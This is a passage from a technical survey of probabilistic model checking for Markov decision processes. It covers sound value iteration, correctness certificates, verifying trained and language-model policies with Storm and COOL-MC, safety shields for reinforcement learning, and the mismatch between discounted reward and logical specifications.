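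Linear programming is the only one of the usual methods guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but it is slow in practice. Hartmanns and colleagues ran 80 benchmark problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. Gurobi, a commercial solver and the fastest linear programming solver they tested, gave 47 correct answers when called from Storm, while plain value iteration in Storm gave 74. Of two solvers using exact fractions, one solved ten problems and the other solved one.

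Most solvers also work with rounded numbers, and rounding can make the answer badly wrong. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of MDPs with two chains of n states, one leading to a win and the other to a loss. At each state, a player can step forward, with a 50% chance of returning to the beginning, or jump to a win or a loss with equal chances. The best policy is to jump near the losing end and step forward everywhere else, which wins with probability 2/3. As n grew, all nine solvers that used rounded arithmetic came to report about 1/2. Three of them, including Gurobi, were right only up to n = 18, and the most robust was right up to n = 34.

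The advantage of stepping over jumping roughly halves with each extra state. By n = 20 it is around one part in a million, about the size of Gurobi's default error tolerance. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ extended the range of correct results to n = 28, but no single tolerance is safe for every model.

### Value iteration and the problem of when to stop

Value iteration turns the argument for the least fixed point into an algorithm that starts from x₀ and applies B repeatedly until the values settle. For the robot's maximum probability of reaching the goal, the values at "start" begin 0, 0.9, 0.92, 0.936, 0.9488 and approach 1. The third value, 0.92, is the answer to the two-step deadline problem solved earlier.

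The values never quite reach 1, so the program needs a rule for stopping. The usual rule is to stop when two successive sets of values differ by less than a chosen ε. However, the values can change very little in one step and still be far from the true probability. Suppose "slow" succeeds with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.2. The values are then 0, 0.9, 0.9001 and so on. With ε = 0.001, the program stops at 0.9001 although the true probability is still 1, which leaves an error 999 times the last change.

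Quatmann and Katoen demonstrated the problem on an MDP with five states whose true maximum probability is 0.75. They ran PRISM and Storm with ε = 10⁻⁶, and both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the requested precision. With ε = 10⁻⁸ the result improved to 0.7497, but the output does not show how much error remains.

In much of reinforcement learning, a discount factor avoids this difficulty by shrinking the remaining error by a known proportion at every step. Reachability probabilities have no discount factor. Value iteration is still guaranteed to be accurate after a known number of iterations, but that number grows exponentially with the size of the model, and Brázdil and colleagues consider it far too pessimistic for most models.

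Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can stop too early for a similar reason. Hartmanns and colleagues give an example in which action a wins with probability 0.1. Action b wins with probability δ/2, loses with probability δ/2, and otherwise returns the player to the same choice, so always choosing b wins with probability 0.5. If the algorithm starts with the policy of choosing a, it compares that policy with trying b once and then choosing a, which wins with probability 0.1 + 0.4δ. When δ = 0.000002, the gain is less than one in a million, so an evaluation accurate to one in a million can miss it and leave the algorithm at 0.1. Exact arithmetic avoids this error.

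### Interval iteration

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. The upper run begins with 1 in every state that might reach the target. Since B is monotone, the true value always lies between the values from the two runs, and the program can stop when those values are close enough. Haddad and Monmege proposed the method in 2014, and Brázdil and colleagues report that they independently arrived at the same stopping rule in an early version of their work.

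Without collapsing, the upper run would fail on the robot's crash probability. It starts at 1, and 1 is a fixed point because of "wait", so it would stay there forever. After collapsing, each step replaces the upper value u with max{0.8u, 0.1}:

| Step | Lower value at "start" | Upper value at "start" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.107 |
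| 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The lower run reaches the right answer after one step, but the program needs ten more steps to establish that it is right. Other models can require many more steps. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration returned a correct result in both tools but took roughly 300,000 iterations.

Sound value iteration often needs fewer iterations. In its basic form, which applies to Markov chains, it computes two probabilities for each undecided state. The first, p, is the probability of reaching the target within k steps, and the second, q, is the probability of remaining undecided for all k steps. If every undecided state had the same chance of eventually reaching the target, that chance would be p/(1 − q). The states usually differ, so the method takes the smallest and largest values of p/(1 − q), multiplies each by the starting state's q, and adds the starting state's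 p to get lower and upper bounds on the starting state's chance of reaching the target. The coin-tossing robot has only one undecided state, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.4 after one step, so both bounds are 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05/0.6 = 1/12, the exact crash probability. On the benchmarks in the paper that introduced it, the method was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

Optimistic value iteration instead runs ordinary value iteration from below, adds a small amount to the result to guess an upper bound, and then applies B to test whether the guess is correct.

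Lower and upper bounds also make it possible to leave parts of a model unexplored. Brázdil and colleagues simulate trajectories, building the model as they go and updating bounds only at the states visited. Unvisited states keep the bounds 0 and 1, which are always correct. If the chance of reaching these states is small enough, the bounds at the initial state can still become tight. For some models, this happens after the program has built only a small fraction of the states.

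### What the tools do now

PRISM still uses the unsound stopping rule by default. As of December 2026, its *Solution methods and options* lists value iteration as the default method for MDPs, stopping when successive values differ by less than 10⁻⁶ in relative terms. Interval iteration is optional. PRISM also stops with an error after 10,000 iterations unless the user raises the limit, so a calculation that needs 300,000 would produce an error, which is safer than a wrong number.

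According to Brázdil and colleagues, Storm's default is also a variant of value iteration. For numerical problems, Storm's *Troubleshooting* page recommends a stricter precision setting or, better, exact rational arithmetic, but warns that exact arithmetic can take much longer. The stricter setting helps only as much as it did in Quatmann and Katoen's example.

Value iteration is popular because it is fast and usually right. Hartmanns and colleagues tested plain value iteration on 80 problems, counting an answer as wrong if its relative error exceeded one in a thousand. It gave five wrong answers in Storm and seven in mcsta, the model checker of the Modest toolset. This error rate is low for exploratory work but high for a safety proof. The problems were chosen partly for their difficulty, so the rate on ordinary models may be lower.

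Switching to a sound algorithm did not always prevent wrong answers. Interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration gave no wrong answers in Storm, but in mcsta they gave 12, 13 and 2, respectively. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that mcsta's code for collapsing end components has bugs, which a proof of the algorithm's correctness would not rule out.

One response is to prove the program correct too. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) did this in Isabelle/HOL in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Their proof goes from the mathematical definition of an MDP to compilable low-level code. The code always rounds the lower values down and the upper values up, so rounding can widen the interval but cannot exclude the true value. They built the code into mcsta and found its speed competitive with existing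 tools. They also found a small omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration, which testing could easily have missed because it affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

The other response is to leave the program unverified and make it supply a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that a much simpler program can check. The theory behind certificates is Knaster and Tarski's theorem about monotone maps.

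The theorem applies to any complete lattice, an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Assignments of numbers between 0 and 1 to states form such a lattice if x ≤ y means that x(s) ≤ y(s) in every state. The theorem states that a monotone map F on a complete lattice has a least fixed point and a greatest fixed point, and that

- the least fixed point is the greatest lower bound of all a with F(a) ≤ a,
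- the greatest fixed point is the least upper bound of all a with a ≤ F(a).

To prove the first part, let m be the greatest lower bound of all a with F(a) ≤ a. For each such a, m ≤ a, so F(m) ≤ F(a) ≤ a. F(m) is therefore also a lower bound, and since m is the greatest one, F(m) ≤ m. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(m)) ≤ F(m), so F(m) is itself one of the elements a, and m ≤ F(m). Hence F(m) = m. Every other fixed point is also one of the elements a, so m is the least fixed point.

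For reachability, this gives a test for upper bounds. If B(x) ≤ x in every state, then the true probabilities are at most x. The checker applies B once and compares the result with x, so it needs no iteration or stopping rule. The test is valid however x was obtained. Optimistic value iteration uses the same test to confirm its guess.

The guess x(start) = 0.3, with x(crash) = 1 and x(goal) = 0, gives B(x)(start) = max{0.24, 0.1, 0.3} = 0.3. It passes the test B(x) ≤ x, so no policy crashes with probability above 0.3. This bound is three times the true maximum of 0.1. The guess x(start) = 0.05 fails because B raises it to 0.1. When a guess passes, its expected next value is no higher than its present value, whichever action the robot takes. This makes it a supermartingale, the basis of the certificates for continuous systems.

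### Why lower bounds need more

The reversed inequality, x ≤ B(x), does not prove that x is a lower bound. The guess 0.3 also satisfies it, since the two sides are equal, but the true probability is 0.1. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, the inequality proves only that x is at most the greatest fixed point, which is 1 here.

The value 0.3 is wrong because only "wait" maintains it. Going slow gives 0.24 and going fast gives 0.1, so a robot that preserves the value 0.3 has to wait forever and therefore never crashes. A valid lower bound must also show progress towards the target.

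Chatterjee and colleagues add a ranking function r, which assigns each state a whole number or infinity. For a maximum probability, they first pick out the actions that maintain the guess, those with x(s) ≤ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′). The certificate is valid if three conditions hold:

1. x ≤ B(x) in every state.
2. Outside the target, r(s) is at least 1 plus the smallest rank that the robot can reach in one step, with positive probability, by an action that maintains the guess.
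3. Every state outside the target with x(s) > 0 has a finite rank.

Under these conditions, the robot can follow actions that keep the expected value of the guess x from falling and always have some chance of lowering the rank. The probability that it stays forever among states of finite rank outside the target is zero, because from each of them it has a positive chance of reaching the target in a bounded number of steps. In the long run it is therefore either in the target, where x is 1, or among states where x is 0. Since the expected value of x has not fallen, the probability of having reached the target is at least the initial x(s).

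For the guess 0.3, only "wait" maintains the value. It leads back to "start", so the rank of "start" would have to be at least 1 plus itself. Only infinity satisfies this, so the third condition fails. For the guess 0.1, "fast" maintains the value and can lead directly to "crash", which has rank 0. The rank of "start" can then be 1, and the certificate is valid.

| Guess for x(start) | B(x)(start) | B(x) ≤ x | x ≤ B(x) | Least rank of "start" | What the certificate proves |
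|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | no | yes | 1 | at least 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | yes | 1 | exactly 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | yes | yes | infinite | at most 0.3 |

Lower bounds on minimum probabilities also need a ranking function, but its condition must hold for every action, because the bound must hold under every policy.

Lower bounds on the probability of reaching a state need a measure of progress, as liveness proofs do, but upper bounds don't, like safety proofs. One application of B is enough to show that a crash probability is at most 0.05, whereas showing that the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9 also takes a ranking function. The reverse holds for the probability of staying safe, because it is a greatest fixed point, so one application of B is enough to prove a lower bound.

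### Results on benchmarks

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound and generated a checker from the proof. The checker uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. They then extended Storm to produce certificates whose upper and lower bounds have a relative difference of at most 10⁻⁶. The certificates work for any finite MDP, including those with end components, so the checker doesn't need to collapse these components.

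Producing valid certificates was harder than expected from the theory. In exact arithmetic, every step of interval iteration gives values that pass the tests. With ordinary rounding, a lower value can come out slightly too high and fail the condition x ≤ B(x), even if it is a true lower bound. Plain interval iteration therefore produced many invalid certificates. Rounding in the safe direction, as Kohlen and colleagues do, helped. Smoothing also helped, though it slows convergence. It replaces each new value with a weighted average of the old and new ones, so that the values keep moving by more than the rounding error.

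With these changes, interval iteration or exact policy iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems within 15 minutes each. For some problems, only one of the two methods succeeded. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually timed out for models with more than ten million. The verified checker usually took at most 30 seconds on models with up to a million states, much of it spent reading the files. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in Storm's new code during development.

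The Isabelle/HOL proof covers the certificate and the MDP, given as a list of states and transition probabilities. Storm builds that list from a description in a modelling language. Neither this step nor the code that writes and reads the files is verified, so if Storm misread a probability in the description, the checker could accept a correct certificate for the wrong MDP.

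## Checking one policy, the best policy and every policy

A verifier can ask about one trained policy, the best possible policy or every policy at once. The recursion for the probability of reaching a bad set answers all three questions, and only the treatment of actions differs. To check one policy π, the verifier averages over the policy's own choices, so that outside the bad set

x(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

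Taking the minimum over actions instead gives the failure probability of the safest policy, and taking the maximum gives the highest failure probability of any policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) call these the minimal and maximal value of a state in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. For the robot, the minimal crash probability is 0, which "always slow" and "always wait" both achieve, and the maximal crash probability is 0.1.

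The maximum covers every policy, including policies with memory and policies not yet trained. An engineer can therefore guarantee, without examining the network, that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.1, and the guarantee still holds after retraining. A limit of 0.05 is below the maximum, so some policy violates it, but the trained policy may not.

If the minimum is above the limit, no policy can meet the limit, and the engineer has to change the environment or the requirement. If the minimum is within the limit, a suitable policy exists, though training may not have found it. When the target is a goal instead of a hazard, the engineer compares the requirement with the maximum. In Frozen Lake, a standard test problem, an agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Gross used Storm to calculate that the best policy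 reaches the goal with probability 0.822. A requirement of 0.9 is therefore impossible to meet, and a policy that achieves 0.822 cannot be improved.

When a limit lies between the minimum and maximum over all policies, only checking the trained policy can show whether it meets the limit. The result applies only to that policy, MDP and initial state, so a retrained policy needs a new check.

### Building the chain for a trained policy

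COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain outwards from the initial state. It runs the network in each state it reaches and adds only the possible next states of the chosen action. If that action is unavailable, the tool substitutes another (in Gross's version, the first available one alphabetically). When no unprocessed states remain, the tool passes the chain to Storm.

For "always slow", the finished chain contains "start" and "goal" but not "crash", so the crash probability is 0.

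The size of the network hardly matters because COOL-MC runs the network once for each reachable state and never analyses its weights. The time this step takes is proportional to the time the network takes to run. Gross and Spieker (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the method therefore works for any number of layers and neurons, provided that the policy is memoryless and the states and actions are discrete.

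The number of reachable states matters far more. A state is usually a combination of variables, such as position, fuel and time of day, and each new variable multiplies the number of combinations. This growth is called state explosion. Six variables with ten values each give a million states, and ten such variables give ten billion.

*COOL-MC* (2026), a study of a policy for managing blood platelet stocks, explains that fixing the policy makes the problem smaller because the resulting chain leaves out states the policy never reaches and keeps only one action in each remaining state. In one simplified stock-market task, a trained policy reached 130 states, whereas the full MDP of a later version of the task has 14,551. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) used a medical benchmark small enough to check both the trained policy and the full MDP, and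 the policy's results were consistent with the minimum and maximum from the full MDP. For larger problems, checking a single policy may be the only feasible option.

A policy can pass despite bad choices in most of the MDP, because states it cannot reach do not count. In Gross's experiments, language models wrote six networks that controlled a taxi, which must complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Two of these networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with probability 1.

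Such mistakes can start to matter when the task changes. All six of Gross's taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross extended the task to three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1, and the other two succeeded with probability 0. Those two failed in states after the second job, which the original check did not cover.

### Policies that choose at random

For a stochastic policy, COOL-MC has to follow every action that has a positive probability and weight its transitions accordingly. Suppose the robot goes fast with probability 1/6 and slow with probability 5/6. At each step it then

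- stays in "start" with probability 5/6 × 0.8 = 2/3,
- reaches the goal with probability 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.9 = 19/60,
- crashes with probability 1/6 × 0.1 = 1/60.

The recursion gives x = 1/60 + (2/3)x, so x = 0.05. The policy exactly meets a crash limit of 0.05, and choosing "fast" any more often would violate it.

An early version of COOL-MC followed only the most likely action. For this robot, it would have checked "always slow" and returned 0. Gross and Spieker showed in 2024 that, for a policy trained on the video game Crazy Climber, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the correct chain gave 1.

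The correct chain may not be much smaller than the MDP. Networks that choose at random usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so the chain contains every state that any policy could reach. In a collision-avoidance task from the same experiments, the most likely actions led to 625 states, while the full stochastic policy reached 15,625, as many as the MDP without a policy. Building and checking the full policy's chain took 1,325 seconds, nearly all of it for building, whereas calculating the maximum collision probability over all policies took two seconds. Calculating the maximum first can therefore save time, because the slower check is unnecessary if the maximum is within the limit. In this case the maximum was 1, so the policy still had to be checked, and its own probability of collision within 100 steps was 0.84.

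The calculation also needs the exact action probabilities. A conventional network outputs them directly. For policies that run on quantum circuits, *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* derives them from a mathematical model of the circuit and its noise. If the physical device has noise that the model omits, the chain only approximates the policy's behavior on that device.

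### Language models as policies

Because the method only needs to run the policy, the policy can be a large language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) tested this with five small open models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. For each reachable state, their program wrote a prompt describing the task and the state, sent it to the model and extracted an action from the reply. If the reply contained no valid action, the program could use a default action. Storm then checked the resulting chain. The verified policy is the combination of prompt, model and reply parser, so changing any of them requires a new check.

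In the study's three tasks, a taxi had to reach a gas station before running out of fuel, an agent had to cross Frozen Lake, and a trader had to build up capital without going bankrupt. For comparison, Gross and colleagues checked policies trained by deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table gives the probability of failure in each task.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
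|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The trained policies did at least as well as the language models everywhere except on Frozen Lake, where Mistral never fell into the water. But Mistral never reached the goal either, because its chain has only four states and the goal is at least six moves from the start. The four states and ten transitions match a policy that always tries to move up, into the edge of the grid, and slides back and forth along the top row forever. The trained policy fell into the water with probability 0.18, which is about the lowest possible for a policy that maximizes its chance of reaching the goal, since that maximum is 0.822.

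The results hold only for fixed random seeds and models with no memory of earlier steps. A language model normally draws each word at random, so the same prompt can produce different actions. Gross and colleagues fixed the seeds so that each state always led to the same action, which made the policy deterministic. Checking a stochastic policy would have required the probability of each possible reply, which they could not calculate because Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide the necessary word probabilities.

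Network size hardly matters except with language models, where each run of the model can be slow. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. Checking the trained policy took less than a second.

The poor scores come from small models from 2025, and newer models do much better on related tasks. In Gross's 2026 experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote the weights of policy networks for Frozen Lake, and all six networks reached the optimal 0.822 at the first attempt. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked models about individual states in seven MDPs, such as which action was best, and graded the answers against Storm's results. On questions chosen for their difficulty, the reasoning model Qwen3.5 averaged 85%,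 Gemma 4 31B 70% and random guessing 51%. But on Frozen Lake, the two larger models each named a best action only 55% of the time. A model that answers well about single states may still fail to reach the goal when used as a policy, so that policy would need its own check.

### Shielding

Checking a finished policy does not prevent accidents while the policy is still learning. A shield is a rule that blocks dangerous actions during training, during use or both. The usual design assigns each action a risk, the lowest failure probability still achievable after taking it:

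risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′),

where V_min is the minimal value. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. If all actions in a state exceed it, a common fallback is to allow only the least risky one.

For the robot, "slow" and "wait" have risk 0, because the robot can go slow from then on, and "fast" has risk 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield always blocks "fast". This is stricter than a crash limit of 0.05, which also allows the policy that goes fast one time in six.

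The shield also lets the robot wait forever. Replacing the safety requirement with reach-avoid does not prevent this, because after any single wait the robot can still go slow and reach the goal almost surely. Each wait therefore has risk 0, even though a robot that always waits never reaches the goal. Adding a deadline prevents endless waiting. Suppose the robot must reach the goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.85, and the shield tracks the number of steps left. The shield allows nine waits, because "fast" still succeeds with probability 0.9 on the last step. After the ninth wait, it blocks every action except "fast".

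Shields can also be too lenient. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions, each with a safe detour and a shortcut that causes a crash with probability 0.05. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows every shortcut, but a robot that takes them all crashes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its design, which ignores risk already taken so that the calculation stays manageable.

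Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and leave policies that are already safe unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that this is possible when the failure limit is 0, but that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 there is an MDP in which no shield does both. Their proof uses an MDP with five states. With a limit of 0.5, it works like a coin toss that sends a robot into a left or a right corridor. In either corridor the robot can drive carefully, which is safe, or recklessly, which always ends in a crash. A policy that is reckless only on the left crashes with probability 0.5 and meets the limit, and so does one that is reckless only on the right. A shield that leaves both policies unchanged has to allow recklessness in both corridors, so it also allows a policy that is reckless in both and always crashes. The shield cannot distinguish these policies in time, because it receives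 only the choices made in the corridor the robot entered.

### Shields that keep track of risk

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. One of them, the optimistic shield, keeps a running total of the risk that a policy has added. Each decision adds the amount by which the choice raises the failure probability above the minimum, multiplied by the probability of having reached that decision along the path taken. The shield intervenes when the total would exceed the gap between the limit and the minimal value of the initial state.

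For the robot with a limit of 0.05, the margin is also 0.05. The policy that goes fast one time in six adds 1/60 at the first decision, 2/3 × 1/60 at the second, and so on. The total approaches 0.05 without exceeding it, so the shield never intervenes. The coin-tossing policy adds 0.05 at the first decision, which uses the whole margin, and would add 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 at the second. The shield therefore allows only the safest actions from the second decision on, which lowers the policy's overall crash probability from 1/12 to 0.05.

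The optimistic shield never blocks a policy that is already safe, but it can let unsafe ones through. In the corridor example, reckless behavior adds only 0.5 along either path, so the shield allows it in both. The pessimistic shield uses the worst case for paths not taken. It guarantees that the policy stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a classical shield, which allows only the safest actions.

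A third design starts from the classical shield and adds recorded decisions one at a time. After each addition, the program calculates the maximum failure probability over all policies that the enlarged shield allows, and keeps the addition only if this maximum is within the limit. This applies the "every policy" recursion to the behaviour that the shield permits, and guarantees that the failure probability of any policy run under the shield stays within the limit.

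Heck and colleagues compared these designs on four small models. The table gives results for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell shows the failure probability, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The "per-choice" shield limits only the risk that each choice adds.

| Task and failure limit | No shield | Per-choice shield | Classical shield | Shield built from recorded decisions |
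|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479 (100%) | 0 (77%) | 0.050 (85%) |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 (100%) | 0 (21%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Larger drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.139 (92%) | 0 (16%) | 0.200 (74%) |

In the first two tasks, the per-choice shield never intervened, and the agent exceeded the limit. In the third, the agent stayed within the limit and the per-choice shield was more permissive than the shield built from recorded decisions, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The guaranteed shields need more computing resources. One that adds decisions while the agent runs handled about 700 queries per second on the smaller drone task, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield. None of the new shields needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

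### Shielding tools in 2026

Most available tools still use the simpler threshold rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduced TempestPy, a Python library built on Storm that adds shields to standard training programs. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, so the learning algorithm must be able to accept such lists. A post-shield replaces a forbidden action after the learner chooses it, which works with any algorithm but can bias what the algorithm learns.

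In one of their tests, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times, averaged over five runs. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In a second test, with a hostile pursuer and a threshold of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal while avoiding capture, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the pursuer effectively.

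Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. This guarantee covers the whole run if the threshold is 0 and a completely safe policy exists. For a higher threshold, it covers only the risk of each action, so risk can still add up over the run, as it does at the junctions. An engineer who needs the failure probability for the whole run can treat the trained policy and its shield as one policy, build the induced chain and calculate the probability with Storm.

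State explosion limits shields more than checks of a single policy, because building a shield requires knowing the risk of every action in every state the learner might enter. TempestPy lists all states explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces. Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out variables that do not affect safety, but choosing which to leave out takes expertise, and a wrong choice undermines the guarantee.

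In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed a shield for a car on a three-lane highway. It was a table with 232,216 entries and took 50 seconds to compute. The table was too large to review by hand, so they summarised it in decision trees. One tree with 57 nodes sorts the states into four classes: safe (every action is within the threshold), critical (only some are), dangerous (none are) and unsafe (a violation has already occurred). Smaller trees, with about 45 nodes on average, then show which actions the shield allows in a given group of critical or dangerous states. At a threshold of 0.05, the robot's "start" state is critical because only "fast", of its three actions, exceeds the threshold.

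## Discounted reward compared with the probability of meeting a specification

Model checkers and shields work with probabilities of success and failure, whereas most learning algorithms maximise discounted reward. A policy that is best by one measure can be poor by the other.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 on arriving at the goal, and every step, including the last, multiplies that reward by γ. The values of the two useful policies are then

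v_slow = 0.2γ / (1 − 0.8γ) and v_fast = 0.9γ.

With γ = 0.9, going slow has a value of 0.643 and going fast has a value of 0.81, so the optimal policy is again "always fast", despite its 10% crash rate. Going slow has the higher value only if γ is above 35/36, or about 0.972. The earlier values of 0.714 and 0.9 did not discount the first step, which does not affect the order.

Discounting by 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance, before every step, that the run ends with no reward. The slow robot needs five steps on average, so its run would often end before it reached the goal. The specification F goal is satisfied however many steps the robot takes to get there.

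### No discount factor works for every MDP

A larger γ corrects the robot's choice, but no γ below 1 is large enough for every MDP. Let "slow" succeed with probability q per step instead of 0.2. Its value is then γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)), and "fast" is worth more whenever

q < 0.9(1 − γ) / (1 − 0.9γ).

The right-hand side is positive for every γ below 1, so for each such γ some positive q satisfies the inequality. For that q, the learner goes fast even though "always slow" reaches the goal almost surely.

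A penalty for crashing does not remove the problem. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.2, a penalty above about 1.86 makes "slow" optimal. But for any fixed penalty c, "fast" has a positive value if its crash probability is below 1/(1 + c), while the value of "slow" tends to 0 as q does, so a small enough q makes "fast" optimal again.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved a much more general result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. A designer who knows an MDP's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities, cannot always find a discounted reward whose optimal policies also maximise the probability of reaching a target. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history.

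The proof uses an MDP with two actions in the initial state. Suppose action 1 leads straight to the goal and action 2 leads to a waiting state that the process never leaves. A correct reward must make the expected discounted reward of action 1 higher by some ε > 0. Because of discounting, rewards after some step t contribute at most ε/2. Now let action 1 reach the goal with probability slightly below 1, and let the waiting state lead to the goal with a tiny probability per step. Action 2 is now better because it reaches the goal with probability 1. But its first t steps are very likely to be the same as before, so action 1 still has the higher expected discounted reward. A small change to the proof gives the same result for safety specifications.

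For a single finite MDP, a suitable γ does exist. With the same reward of 1 on first reaching the goal, the value of each policy approaches its probability of reaching the goal as γ approaches 1. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and for every γ at least one of them is optimal, so once γ is close enough to 1, the differences in their probabilities of reaching the goal outweigh the effect of discounting. How close γ must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

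### What discounting buys

Discounting makes the Bellman operator a contraction, meaning that it brings any two value functions closer together. Let D be the largest difference between value functions u and v in any state. For a given action, the rewards cancel, so the two updated values differ by γ times an average of differences that are each at most D, which is at most γD. Taking the maximum over actions cannot increase this bound.

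A contraction has only one fixed point, because the distance D between any two fixed points must satisfy D ≤ γD and so must be 0. Repeated updates approach the fixed point from any initial guess. They also provide a reliable stopping rule, because if the last update changed no value by more than ε, the remaining error is at most εγ/(1 − γ).

Without discounting, every number from 0.1 to 1 was a fixed point of the equation for the robot's maximum crash probability, because of the action "wait". With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes x = max{0.72x, 0.09, 0.9x}, and its only solution is 0.09. Discounting makes the solution unique, but that solution is below the true probability of 0.1.

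Uniqueness matters even more when the learner has no model. Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, keeps an estimate for each action in each state. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that without discounting, Q-learning can get stuck at a false fixed point. Suppose the robot can only go fast or wait, and both estimates of the probability of reaching the goal start at 1. Experience lowers the estimate for "fast" to 0.9. Waiting leads back to "start", where the best estimate is still 1, so the estimate for "wait" never falls and the learned policy waits forever.

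Raising γ to get the right policy weakens the contraction:

| γ | "Fast" wins if "slow" succeeds per step with probability below | Updates that guarantee a 1,000-fold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 0.0089 | 6,905 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 69,075 |

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, add that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. Neural networks may also fail to represent the small differences in value between good and bad actions over long horizons.

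### Rewards built from automata

Researchers have tried to derive rewards from the specification automatically. Most of their methods cover all omega-regular properties, the class that Rabin automata recognise, which includes every LTL formula. The learner works on the product of the MDP and an automaton, and the reward depends on the automaton's acceptance condition.

The obvious scheme gives a reward for every accepting transition, but this measures how often such transitions occur, while the formula requires only that they occur infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that guarantees an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, has an accepting transition at every step and otherwise has none. The first receives an average reward of 0.1 per step and the second 0.5, although the first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with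 probability 0.5. They also found counterexamples to a 2014 scheme that rewarded one Rabin pair at a time. In one, a policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, but only if it is prepared to satisfy either pair, depending on chance.

Their own construction, from 2018, adds a terminal state to the product. Every accepting transition now leads to the terminal state with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as before. The only reward is for reaching the terminal state. A trajectory with infinitely many accepting transitions gets there almost surely, while one with only k accepting transitions gets there with probability 1 − ζᵏ. If a policy satisfies the formula with probability a, its probability p of reaching the terminal state therefore satisfies

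a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f,

where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the trajectory settles into its final set of states.

Therefore, when ζ is above some threshold less than 1, a policy that maximises p also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The threshold depends on f and on the gap between the best and second-best policies, both of which are unknown during learning. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, a policy that maximises p does too, for every ζ between 0 and 1.

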